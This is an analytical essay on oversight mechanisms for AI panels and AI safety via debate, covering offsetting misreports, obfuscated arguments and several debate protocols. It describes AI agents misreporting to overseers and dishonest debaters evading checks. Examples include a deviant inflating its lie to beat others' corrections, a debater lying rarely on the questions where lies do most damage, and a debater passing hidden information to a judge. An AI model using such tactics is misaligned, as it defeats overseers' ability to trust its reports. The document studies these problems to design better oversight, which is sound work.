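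Such beliefs are odd, because each agent expects the others to differ from it in exactly the way that hides its own evidence. Bergemann and Morris report from their earlier work that these beliefs cannot arise if all the agents start from one shared probability distribution and update it on what each has seen. With a shared distribution, every equilibrium gives the right outcome for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. An overseer needs the contraction property when it can't assume that the agents' beliefs come from a shared distribution.

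These results all assume that every agent is rational, has the payoffs in the model, and knows that the same is true of the others. They therefore do not cover a panel in which one agent will lie regardless of its payoffs.

### One agent that keeps lying

Bergemann and Morris do not work out what happens when one agent is committed to a lie. The derivation below and the later figures based on it are original, and take only the best-response formula from their work.

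Suppose one agent over-reports by $\delta$, and the other $n-1$ agents know this and respond as well as they can. Let $m$ be the amount by which each of them misreports. Each faces one lie of $\delta$ and $n-2$ misreports of $m$, so

$$m=-\gamma\big(\delta+(n-2)m\big)\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=\frac{-\gamma\delta}{1+\gamma(n-2)}$$

The error in the sum of all the reports is

$$\delta+(n-1)m=\frac{\delta(1-\gamma)}{1+\gamma(n-2)}$$

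With $n=5$, $\gamma=0.2$ and $\delta=0.4$, each of the four other agents under-reports by 0.05, which cuts the total error from 0.4 to 0.2. The overseer sets the size of the review at 1.8 times the total, so the review is too large by 0.36 instead of 0.72. The loss in overall value is half the square of that excess, so it falls by three quarters.

The lie destroys incentive robustness, but the agents who respond by misreporting partly offset its effect on the outcome. The reverse holds under the median rule, where a dishonest agent can shift the score but the others still have no reason to lie.

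The other four agents offset the false report because doing so raises their own payoffs, not to help the overseer. If all five types are 0.5, each agent's payoff is 3.465 when everybody is honest, ignoring any fixed payment. When the fifth agent reports 0.9, an agent that stays honest gets 4.041, because the review is larger and the overseer bears its cost. If that agent instead under-reports by 0.08 while the other three stay honest, it gets 4.047, since it gives up less reward and loses little from the slightly smaller review. Lying therefore gains it only 0.006. A modest reluctance to lie, like the one Brown and colleagues found in people who had to type a false statement, would outweigh this gain. So would a small bonus for accuracy, if the overseer could check individual reports later. But the gain rises with the square of the lie to be offset, so a designer would have to set the bonus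 for the largest lie they expect.

The direction of the response also depends on the sign of $\gamma$. When other agents' evidence makes the review less valuable to an agent, $\gamma$ is negative, and an upward lie gives the others reason to lie upward too. With $\gamma=-0.2$ and the same lie of 0.4, each of the four other agents over-reports by 0.2, and the total error triples to 1.2. The contraction property still holds, because it limits the size of $\gamma$ but not its sign. A designer could therefore prove that truth is the only rational report among well-behaved agents and still have a mechanism that triples the error from one agent's lie.

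### Adjustment in rounds

The figure of −0.05 assumes that each agent correctly anticipates the other agents' corrections. Agents might instead reach it by trial and error, each responding to what the others did in the previous round. If all four adjust at once, the first correction is too large, because each agent ignores the corrections the other three are about to make.

| Round | Each agent's misreport | Error in the total |
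|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −0.032 | 0.272 |
| 3 | −0.0608 | 0.1568 |
| 4 | −0.0435 | 0.2259 |
| Limit | −0.05 | 0.2 |

In every round, the difference from −0.05 changes sign and shrinks to $\gamma(n-2)=0.6$ of its previous size. An overseer would get a better total than in equilibrium if it stopped after one round, and a worse total if it stopped after two.

When $\gamma(n-2)$ is greater than 1, the swings grow. With five agents, this happens above $\gamma=1/3$. At $\gamma=0.5$, each of the other four agents under-reports by 0.08 in equilibrium, and the total error is only 0.08. But when the four adjust simultaneously, their individual errors go to −0.2, then +0.1, −0.35 and +0.325. If their types are all 0.5, they soon reach the limits of the scale and alternate between reporting 0 and 1. The total error then alternates between −1.6 and 2.4, although the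 initial lie was only 0.4.

A larger panel reduces the equilibrium error but can prevent agents that adjust simultaneously from reaching equilibrium. At $\gamma=0.2$, the equilibrium error is half the original lie with five agents and about 29% of it with eleven. But with eleven agents, $\gamma(n-2)$ is 1.8, so agents that adjust simultaneously never reach that equilibrium.

Taking turns avoids the problem. In the $\gamma=0.5$ example, the first agent to adjust under-reports by 0.2, the second sees that half the adjustment has already been made and under-reports by 0.1, and the next two under-report by 0.05 and 0.025. Further turns bring all four misreports towards −0.08. The reports converge for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 because each agent's adjustment lowers the same function (a weighted sum of squares and products of the misreports), which has a single minimum. Li and colleagues use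 a function of this kind to show that taking turns also leads to equilibrium when an overseer averages reports and each agent wants the average close to its own target.

### Agents that share one goal

At $\gamma=1$ every agent values the review at the sum of everyone's evidence. This is the case of common interests, and it naturally describes reviewers who are all trying to estimate one fact.

Bergemann and Morris give a statistical basis for $\gamma$ with two agents. Each agent cares about a quantity that combines a part common to both agents and a private part, and sees one noisy signal of that quantity. The other agent's signal matters more when an agent's own signal is noisy and the common part is important. If the common part, the private parts and the noise all have the same variance, $\gamma=0.2$. If there are no private parts and the two signals are equally noisy, $\gamma=1$. The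 second case describes two models that have equally good evidence about whether a program is safe and no separate stake in the answer.

With common interests, the best-response formula reduces to making the total right, so the other agents can cancel the lie completely. If one of five agents over-reports by 0.4, the other four can each under-report by 0.1, or one can under-report by 0.4 while the other three tell the truth. Any other split that adds up to −0.4 is also an equilibrium.

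Because the agents can split the correction in different ways, they face a coordination problem. If each of the four agents assumes that the other three will stay honest, each corrects the lie in full, and the total error goes from 0.4 to −1.2. The overseer would have been better off if all four had ignored the lie. If they notice the overshoot and again respond all at once, each wants to over-report by 0.8. With types of 0.5, they can over-report by only 0.5, and the error becomes 2.4.

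The same thing happens without any payments when an overseer takes the mean of three scores. Say two reviewers both want the final score to be 5, and a third always reports 10. The first two then need reports that add up to 5, such as 0 and 5 or 2.5 and 2.5. Li and colleagues show that agents with a shared target can have infinitely many equilibria like this. If both reviewers act alone and report 0, the mean is 3.33 instead of 5.

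Bergemann and Morris conclude that "if there are exact common interests, then robust implementation will be impossible", meaning that no mechanism can guarantee the right outcome for every set of beliefs that rational agents might hold. The ex-post guarantee still holds, so agents with common interests have no reason to lie if they trust each other, but the outcome may be badly wrong if they don't.

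Models that share the overseer's goal may still misreport, contrary to what people sometimes hope of aligned models. If one model on a panel is known to exaggerate, the shared goal gives the others a reason to shade their reports, unless they also value honesty for its own sake.

People do correct for a known bias in this way. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005) ran elections between two options, A and B, and paid "independent" voters when the right option won. Some independents learned which option was right, and the rest learned nothing. Some elections also included partisans, who always voted for A.

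Without partisans, theory predicts that uninformed independents abstain when A and B are equally likely to be right, so that informed voters decide. With partisans, it predicts that some of the uninformed vote for B to cancel the partisans' votes for A, so that the informed still decide. It predicts this even when A is somewhat more likely to be right and a vote for B goes against the voter's own best guess. Battaglini and colleagues found that people behaved largely as predicted. Individual voters did not compensate fully, but the offsetting votes made election results nearly as accurate as they could have been without partisans.

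Voting for B in that experiment was a strategic choice, not a false statement, so the voters did not have to overcome any dislike of lying. Their problem was also made easier by the fact that a partisan's vote was completely predictable.

### What the others need to know about the deviant

The knowledge an agent needs to correct for others' reports depends on the mechanism. When an overseer takes the mean and each agent has a fixed target for it, an agent only needs to see the others' reports. Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't need to know what the others want. If the mean is higher than its target, it can lower its own report.

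In the public project, an agent has to know how false the other reports are to choose its own. If another agent reports 0.9, the agent has no reason to adjust its own report if the 0.9 is true, but it has reason to under-report if the other agent's true type is 0.5. The formula for $m$ assumed that the four agents knew the size and direction of the lie. To know this, they would need to have seen some of the deviant's evidence or to know its habits well.

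Suppose the other four agents know only that the fifth may lie by up to 0.4 in either direction and that the rest of them are rational. An agent that suspects under-reporting will over-report to compensate, and will over-report more if it thinks the other three have also under-reported. Let $b$ be the largest misreport that some belief can justify. Then $b=0.2(0.4+3b)$, which gives $b=0.2$. In the worst case, the fifth agent over-reports by 0.4, while each of the other four believes that everyone else under-reported by the maximum and so over-reports by 0.2. The total error is then 1.2, compared with 0.2 when the four understand the lie and 0.4 when they don't adjust their reports.

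Suspicion of a lie is enough to make agents misreport. The payoffs in the model are quadratic, so an agent responds to the lie it expects on average. Suppose the four agents think there is an even chance that the fifth is committed to over-reporting by 0.4, when in fact it is honest. Each of the four under-reports by 0.025, and the total is too low by 0.1. If the fifth agent is strategic and knows about the suspicion, it will over-report by about 0.02 to offset their under-reporting, even though it has no hostile aim.

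Slight suspicion does little harm under the contraction property. Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris allow each agent's payoffs to differ slightly from the designer's model. They also allow payoffs to be completely different with some small probability, provided that the agents regard this as unlikely. They prove that if these departures are small enough, every rationalizable report stays close to the truth and the outcome stays close to the best one. The theorem covers the public project for non-negative $\gamma$ below $1/(n-1)$. Its guarantee does not apply once panel members have good reason to think that one of them is deviant.

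### Spreading the dependence evenly

The overseer may not know which agent is at fault either. *Efficient Full Implementation via Transfers* (Ollár and Penta, 2022) studies the same kind of public project with agents who make mistakes. A faulty agent works out its best report but submits one that differs from it by up to $\varepsilon$. The designer doesn't know how many agents are faulty or which ones, and judges a payment scheme by the largest misreport that could result.

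Their formula is a matrix version of the calculation for $b$. If $S$ is the matrix whose entries record how strongly each agent's best report depends on each other agent's report, the largest possible misreports are

$$(I-S)^{-1}e$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $e$ lists $\varepsilon$ for each faulty agent and 0 for the others. With five agents, $\gamma=0.2$ and one faulty agent, that agent may end up wrong by $1.67\varepsilon$ and each of the others by $0.83\varepsilon$. The faulty agent's own error grows because it may also respond to misreports that it expects from the others.

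A designer can change whose reports each agent's payment depends on. Ollár and Penta consider a scheme in which agent 1's payment depends on agent 2's report and everyone else's depends on agent 1's. A fault in agent 3, 4 or 5 then affects nobody else, but a fault in agent 1 or 2 can produce a misreport of $2.78\varepsilon$. Ollár and Penta prove that when the designer does not know where the fault will be, the safest scheme spreads the dependence equally, so that no agent is critical. The original payments already do this when every pair of agents has the same $\gamma$.

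When interdependence is uneven, the proof gives less than an ex-post guarantee. The equal scheme makes honesty optimal only for agents who believe that all the others' types have the same average, though they don't need to know what it is. An earlier paper, *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions* (Ollár and Penta, 2017), showed more generally that a designer with some information about agents' beliefs can use it to make their reports depend less on one another, and that truthful reporting is the only outcome if this dependence is weak enough.

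One fix for the common-interest problem is to appoint one agent as the corrector and have the rest report honestly. This prevents four agents from all correcting the same lie, but it makes the outcome depend on the corrector, which could itself be the deviant.

### How a deviant can use the correction

A deviant that understands the formula can offset the other agents' corrections by telling a bigger lie. With five agents and $\gamma=0.2$, the others cancel half of any lie they know about. To raise the total by 0.4, the deviant over-reports by 0.8, and the other four under-report by 0.1 each. If they don't notice that the lie has doubled, they correct too little and the total rises by more than 0.4.

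The reporting scale limits how far an agent can exaggerate. An agent with a type of 0.5 can over-report by at most 0.5, which moves the total by at most 0.25 after the other agents correct for it. A narrower scale reduces a deviant's influence, but it also reduces the others' ability to offset it. If the agents have common interests and coordinate perfectly, exaggeration has no effect until the correcting agents reach the end of the scale.

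A deviant can also gain by telling the truth. Suppose it wants a smaller security review and has a reputation for over-reporting by 0.4. The other four agents each under-report by 0.05 in anticipation. If the deviant now reports honestly, the total is too low by 0.2. The deviant can't be caught in a false report, because the only false reports came from the four agents trying to offset the one they expected. Under common interests, the same tactic lowers the total by the full 0.4.

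### When the overseer needs the individual reports

So far the overseer has cared only about the total. In the main example, correction halves the error in the total but turns one false report into five. The absolute errors in the individual reports add up to 0.4 if the other four agents stay honest and 0.6 if they misreport to correct the total.

Oversight often depends on those individual reports. An overseer may use each reviewer's report to decide which part of a program to repair, or compare it with a later audit to decide how far to trust that reviewer. Such an audit would find that all five agents had misreported. Penalising every false report would punish the four agents whose lies improved the outcome, but excusing such lies would let any agent that gets caught claim that its lie helped too.

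Correction also conflicts with the usual remedy of discarding a bad report. Suppose the overseer identifies the deviant after the reports are in and adds up only the other four reports. Their total would be exactly right if those four agents had been honest, but it is too low by 0.2 because they adjusted for the report that the overseer discarded. The overseer could add the correction back if it knew $\gamma$, the size of the lie, and what the four agents had believed about it, but an overseer with that information would have little need for the reports.

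Asking the agents whether they adjusted their reports may not help. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied language models that made decisions in pairs and found little connection between who they said was responsible for a decision and how much each had compromised. The paper warns against relying on such self-reports for oversight.

### How closely AI panels fit the model

AI oversight resembles the public project in that reviewers hold different evidence, each reviewer's evidence affects what the others should want, and the overseer combines their numbers into one decision.

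Other features of the model are harder to find in practice. The designer has to know $\gamma$ to calculate the payments, every type has to fit on a single scale, and the agents have to care about their payments in the way the formula assumes. Few existing panels pay their members by a similar rule. The exact figures, such as a lie reduced by half, are results of the model, not predictions about real panels. The more general lesson holds whenever an agent's best report depends on how false it thinks the others' reports are.

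Language models may also not respond to incentives as precisely as the theory requires. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), models submitted preference rankings under several rules for matching participants with partners. Under the Boston mechanism, which is easy to manipulate, models that misreported got partners they liked better than the ones they would have got if everyone had been truthful. Under EADA, a more complicated rule, models also misreported but often ended up worse off. Models like these might well attempt a corrective misreport and get its size or direction wrong.

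Models can also fail to correct false reports at all. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent told another how much each available option was worth, and 72 of its 128 reports were false. The second agent had no other source of information. It chose the options with inflated values and left the truly valuable ones for the first agent.

Other evidence suggests that agents imitate a false report rather than correct for it. The models in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* moved towards their partners about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment seen between people. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), agents that had accepted a false claim about a colleague's travel plans gave the false answer again in 58% of retests when they saw the whole conversation. An agent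 that believes a lie sees no error to offset, so it repeats the lie and the overseer receives the same error from both agents.

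## Debate between two AI systems when one is dishonest

In debate, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who could not answer it alone, and the judge picks a winner. Debate rewards the second system for exposing the first one's errors. This is meant to keep the second system from repeating a false report, which would give the overseer no new information.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to debate before a human judge. Both debaters see a question and state an answer, and they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and training rewards each debater for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test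 in each setting.

Suppose two debaters are asked where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line until it reaches a statement the judge can assess. The judge never hears most of the relevant considerations, and relies on each debater having had a reason to raise the one most damaging to the other's case.

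### What zero-sum rewards guarantee

Papers on debate usually call the debaters Alice and Bob. In most protocols Alice defends an answer and Bob attacks it. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Let $u(a,b)$ be Alice's expected reward when she plays strategy $a$ and he plays $b$, so that Bob's reward is $-u(a,b)$. In an equilibrium $(a^*,b^*)$, Bob can't gain by switching to another strategy. Because his gains are her losses, it follows that

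$$u(a^*,b)\;\ge\;u(a^*,b^*)\quad\text{for every }b$$

Alice's equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees her at least the equilibrium reward against any opponent, which an ordinary equilibrium strategy does not. The guarantee holds whether Bob wants to win, wants something else, or is broken.

A strategy that guarantees some reward may not be the best reply to a particular opponent, though. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random guarantees a draw on average, but playing paper is better against an opponent who always plays rock. Similarly, an honest debater may be guaranteed a reward against an opponent that deviates, yet be able to earn more by lying. Honesty is guaranteed to remain a best reply only if it is certain to win, because no strategy can do better than that. A protocol that brings the honest debater closer to a certain win leaves it less to gain by lying.

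The guarantee also needs exactly two players. Suppose three debaters can accuse one another of lying. After a false accusation, the accuser and the accused each lose 1 point, because the judge is left with some doubt about both, and the third debater gains 2. The rewards sum to zero, and making no false accusations is an equilibrium, since an accuser only loses by making one. But if Alice falsely accuses Bob anyway, Bob loses a point even though he did nothing wrong. With two debaters and zero-sum rewards, Bob would have gained the point Alice lost.

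Two debaters have the same problem if their rewards do not sum to zero. Without the third debater, but with both penalties still in place, Alice can again lower Bob's reward by accepting a lower reward herself. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, but concluded that this would make the scheme worse. Nobody has an independent test of honesty, so the debaters could collude on statements that sound consistent but are all false.

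### Narrowing a lie down to one step

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which assumes that the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power. A protocol in this setting needs proofs of two properties. Completeness means that a debater can successfully defend a true claim, and soundness means that a debater can refute a false one.

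One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The protocol makes her split the range in half and give a count for each half. The true counts are 4 and 2, so if her counts add up to 7, at least one must be false. Say she gives 4 and 3. Bob picks the upper half, where her count is false, and she has to split it again.

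| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts for the halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Alice ends up claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to check that number. Doubling the range adds only one split. Irving and colleagues use a similar argument to show that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

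If Bob is dishonest and Alice's counts are all true, the judge will find that she was right whichever range Bob picks. The verdict is therefore correct as long as one of the two debaters plays honestly and well, so the protocol has outcome robustness against one deviant.

A small experiment in the same paper set an honest debater against a liar. Both saw an image of a handwritten digit and chose pixels to reveal, one at a time, to the judge, a simple neural network. They could not fake pixels. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% if the liar could switch digits during the debate. Making a liar commit early is a large part of why debate works, and every later protocol does it in some form.

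Training might not settle on the honest equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to refute lies because they no longer encounter any. One debater can then win by lying again.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The honest strategy in the prime-counting game wins in theory, but it requires Bob to know which of Alice's counts is false. The best known method for counting primes exactly takes time exponential in the length of the number, so a real AI system could not use this strategy for very large ranges.

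In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

The standard example also uses prime numbers. Let $x$ be the product of two very large primes, and suppose Alice claims that $x$ is itself prime. Both debaters could use a fast test to find that she is wrong. But Alice divides the numbers below $x$ into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of $x$. One of these claims is false, but to find out which, Bob would have to factor $x$, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that being hard. If Bob guesses instead, with $q$ intervals at each of $d$ levels, he may have only a $1/q^d$ chance of picking the false claim at every level. With 100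 intervals and three levels, that is one in a million.

This is consistent with the zero-sum argument that an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game's value against any opponent, because that value depends on which strategies the debaters can carry out. If neither debater can factor large numbers, the liar may hold the winning position.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making one debater, Alice, write out every step of her argument. The other debater, Bob, points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob finds errors by repeating the computation, which takes him about as long as it took Alice. An honest debater with ordinary computing power can therefore beat a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. If human judgments are predictable,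 the honest side always wins.

Human judgments usually vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol for steps with uncertain answers. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must judge whether one study has a clear methodological flaw. She states the probability that a human rater would say it does, for example 3/4. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many raters and compares the share who say the study is flawed with her figure.

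If Bob doesn't dispute Alice's stated probability, the debate continues with one answer, drawn at random with that probability. To make the draw, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and drops the whole-number part of the sum. If either debater picks its number uniformly at random and independently of the other's, the result is also uniformly random, so the other debater can't control it. This deals with a weakness that Irving and colleagues pointed out in their own scheme, where a dishonest debater could choose a series of random events that are each plausible but together very improbable.

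When human judgments are uncertain, the honest side's chance of winning is at least 3/5 against any opponent. The overseer can raise this by repeating the debate, and a majority vote over 101 debates is right at least about 98% of the time. The number of human judgments needed is independent of the argument's length but grows with the square of $K$, a measure of how strongly the conclusion depends on small errors in those judgments. The constants in the proof are so large that, even for $K=1$, the formula requires about 20 million ratings of the one disputed step. Proofs of this kind are rarely optimized for the smallest possible constant, so a practical version might need far fewer.

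A judge may need to read very little when human judgment is not the limiting factor. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate about a computation made of simple logic gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, names one that he says is wrong, and the judge reads Bob's choice and three of Alice's values. For a million gates, the judge reads at most 23 bits. The paper assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and leaves open whether the figure holds without it.

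The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice needs a complete argument that a human could in principle check from end to end. For a large program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The original scheme let debaters expand only the part in dispute.

### Betting on where the flaw is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) return to arguments that debaters expand only in part. In their protocol, Bob, the estimator, now only has to give reasonable odds on where the flaw might be, rather than find it. They published the protocol in 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026.

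At the start, Alice answers the question and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice states whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of answers to the sub-claims.
3. The protocol works out what Bob's new probabilities imply about the earlier claim. Alice gains reward if his earlier figure was off in the direction she named, and loses reward if it was off in the other direction.
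4. Alice picks a sub-claim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so that a debater's earlier gains cannot outweigh the loss from being caught late. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

Suppose Alice splits a claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick a part where his estimate is badly wrong, but her obfuscation no longer helps because it hides the flaw from her too. She will probably pick a true part, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and gain very little.

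The soundness guarantee is weaker than in the earlier protocols. If $V$ is Alice's total reward, $d$ the number of levels and $\rho$ a limit on how fragile her argument may be, then for every strategy of Alice's there is some strategy of Bob's such that, on average over questions,

$$\mathbb{E}[V]\;\le\;\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computation. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, so she does better by being right more often.

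Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in equilibrium Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly. The inequality concerns an average, so it doesn't limit which questions she gets wrong. A dishonest agent could lie rarely, and only on the questions where lies do the most damage.

The theorem also depends on the order of the strategies, because it fixes Alice's strategy first and then guarantees that Bob has one that beats it. The corresponding equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The theorem does not guarantee that a single strategy for Bob can beat every strategy Alice might use. If Alice's behaviour changes after training, she may face a Bob who was trained against a different strategy.

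Even for a fixed Alice, the theorem only shows that a suitable Bob exists. The proof builds his strategy step by step, and each step uses the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. An overseer has to hope that training finds such a Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving Bob several training updates for every update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best response. His strategy may also take a lot of computation, since the bound on its size grows as $2^{3q}$ for $q$ sub-claims. That factor is about 33,000 with five sub-claims and about $10^{18}$ with 20.

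### Penalising fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a later protocol that handles the same class of problems without asking Bob for probabilities. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. She loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim for the next round.

The paper's running example is a modelling assumption in social science, which counts as justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do, when in fact the assumption is unjustified and at most half of them do. She must have misreported at least $2/3-1/2=1/6$ of all the papers, and these are all among the papers she cites as support. If Bob picks one of the cited papers at random, he exposes a lie with probability at least

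$$\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac14$$

He doesn't need any idea of which papers are bad. In the original debate he would have had to know.

If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, a single misreported paper is enough to make her conclusion false. Bob would find it only one time in 50, so the protocol lets him object that her case is too sensitive. For 99 papers, the same reasoning gives these figures:

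| Papers Alice cites as support | Fewest she must have misreported if her conclusion is false | Bob's chance of exposing a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |

The last column is the fractional block sensitivity of Alice's case, which extends the idea from majority votes to any rule for combining sub-claims. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge 0$ so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

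$$\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every sensitive block }B$$

When Alice cites 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. Giving each paper a weight of 1/17 satisfies the condition, and the total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9.

Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would reverse it, so they form a sensitive block with a total weight of at least 1. If the overseer has limited the sensitivity to $\rho$, Bob picks a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$.

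The limit rules out some ordinary forms of reasoning. When a conclusion depends on every step, as in a mathematical proof, reversing any one step reverses the conclusion, so a 200-step proof has a sensitivity of 200. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested handling mathematical sub-claims separately, by asking debaters for proofs that a computer can check.

### What it costs to catch a lie

A sub-claim may itself be too hard for the judge, in which case Alice has to break it down further. If the debate goes through $d$ levels, Bob has to land on a false answer at each of them, and his chance of exposing a false claim is at least

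$$\rho^{-d}$$

With $\rho=4$ and three levels, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, so the overseer repeats the debate and rejects the claim if Alice loses even once. For a problem of size $n$, about $\rho^d\log n$ repetitions make the chance of missing a lie negligible. In the example, 293 debates are enough to catch it with 99% probability. Checking every paper at every level would require looking at $99^3$, or about 970,000, items.

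Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human check for the same problem, if human judgments are predictable. But Alice would have to write out all 970,000 items, and Bob would have to find the bad one among them. The newer protocol saves the debaters this work, but the human has to judge one item at the end of each of the 293 debates.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose a checker wants to be right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and every step of Alice's argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$. The number of human judgments the checker must consult is then at least

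$$(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$$

For 99% reliability in the example, this gives a bound of 63 consultations. The bound holds even if Bob is honest, works with the judge and sees Alice's whole argument in advance, though it counts his consultations as well as the judge's. At a single level, however a checker chooses among the 66 cited papers, Alice can put her lies in the 17 it is least likely to look at. A single look then finds a lie with probability at most 17/66.

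The bound assumes that human judgment is a black box, meaning that the checker can ask for a judgment but can't examine how the human reached it. It also assumes that the items at the bottom of the argument are all different, since otherwise one check could settle many of them. Classical results on interactive proofs do better by using the code of the computation they verify, but nobody can read the code of a human judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the risk of a dishonest second debater by having a single AI system prove its answer without an opponent. This works if the computation tolerates errors in a small share of the human judgments, which is a special case of low sensitivity, or if the judgments have a particular algebraic structure, which the lower bound does not assume.

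### In what sense honesty is dominant

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes honest and correct play as a dominant strategy for both debaters on each question. This is strictly true for Alice when she has the right answer and a sufficiently stable argument for it. She then wins with certainty whatever Bob does, so lying cannot improve her result.

Bob's prescribed strategy is only approximately the best reply to a dishonest Alice, and only over many repetitions. Suppose Alice always misreports the same paper along with a varying set of others. If Bob has noticed this habit, he can pick that paper and win a one-level debate every time, whereas following the prescribed odds would win about a quarter of the time. As in rock-paper-scissors, the prescribed strategy guarantees a minimum chance of winning against every possible Alice, but it is not the best reply to each one. After enough repetitions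 it catches a false claim almost every time, so Bob can gain almost nothing by using another strategy. Departing from the odds to exploit a habit also does little harm to the overseer, because Bob is not lying when he does so.

| Protocol | An honest debater beats | On which questions | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Any opponent | Each question | Enough computing power to find any flaw |
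| Doubly-efficient debate | Any opponent | Each question | A full argument that a human could check |
| Prover-estimator debate | As Alice, any Bob; as Bob, one fixed Alice for whom he has prepared | Most questions as Alice, on average as Bob | A stable argument, and training that finds the right Bob |
| Sensitivity-limited debate | Any opponent, with enough repetitions | Each question | A stable argument |

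The size of the incentive matters as well as its direction. In a single debate with $\rho=4$ and three levels, lying may lower Alice's chance of winning by only 1/64. A debater that cares only about winning will still avoid the lie, but one with even a slight interest in a false verdict may lie unless the overseer repeats the debate many times or penalizes a loss heavily.

The guarantee also covers only the verdict. A debater usually has several winning arguments, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that the debater can use the choice among them to convey other information to the judge without losing.

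### Questions without a stable argument

Alice is certain to win only if she has a stable argument, and some true claims don't have one. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If Alice reports this honestly, her argument has a sensitivity of 50, which is over the limit of 4, so she loses at once even though she is right.

She can do better by exaggerating, which the published theorems do not cover. If she claims that 66 papers support the assumption, she misreports 16 papers and her case passes the sensitivity test. In a one-level debate, Bob's random pick exposes her with probability 16/66, so she wins 76% of the time. She could also give the wrong answer and claim that 66 papers fail to support the assumption, when only 49 do. She would then misreport 17 papers and win 74% of the time. Honesty is the worst of her three options, and the protocol barely favours the right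 answer over the wrong one. With many repetitions she loses whichever option she chooses, so the overseer accepts nothing false but gives her no reason to be honest.

The overseer could raise the limit to 50 and accept the honest report, but a higher limit requires more debates. For a three-level argument, the number needed for 99% reliability rises from 293 to about 576,000.

Prover-estimator debate needs the same kind of stability to protect an honest Alice, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that rejecting unstable arguments errs on the side of safety. They argue that one should distrust any argument that depends on many imprecise judgments all being exactly right. This is reasonable for a debate about a large body of evidence, but less helpful when the overseer has to decide a close case or when the truth depends on one detail, as the safety of a program often does.

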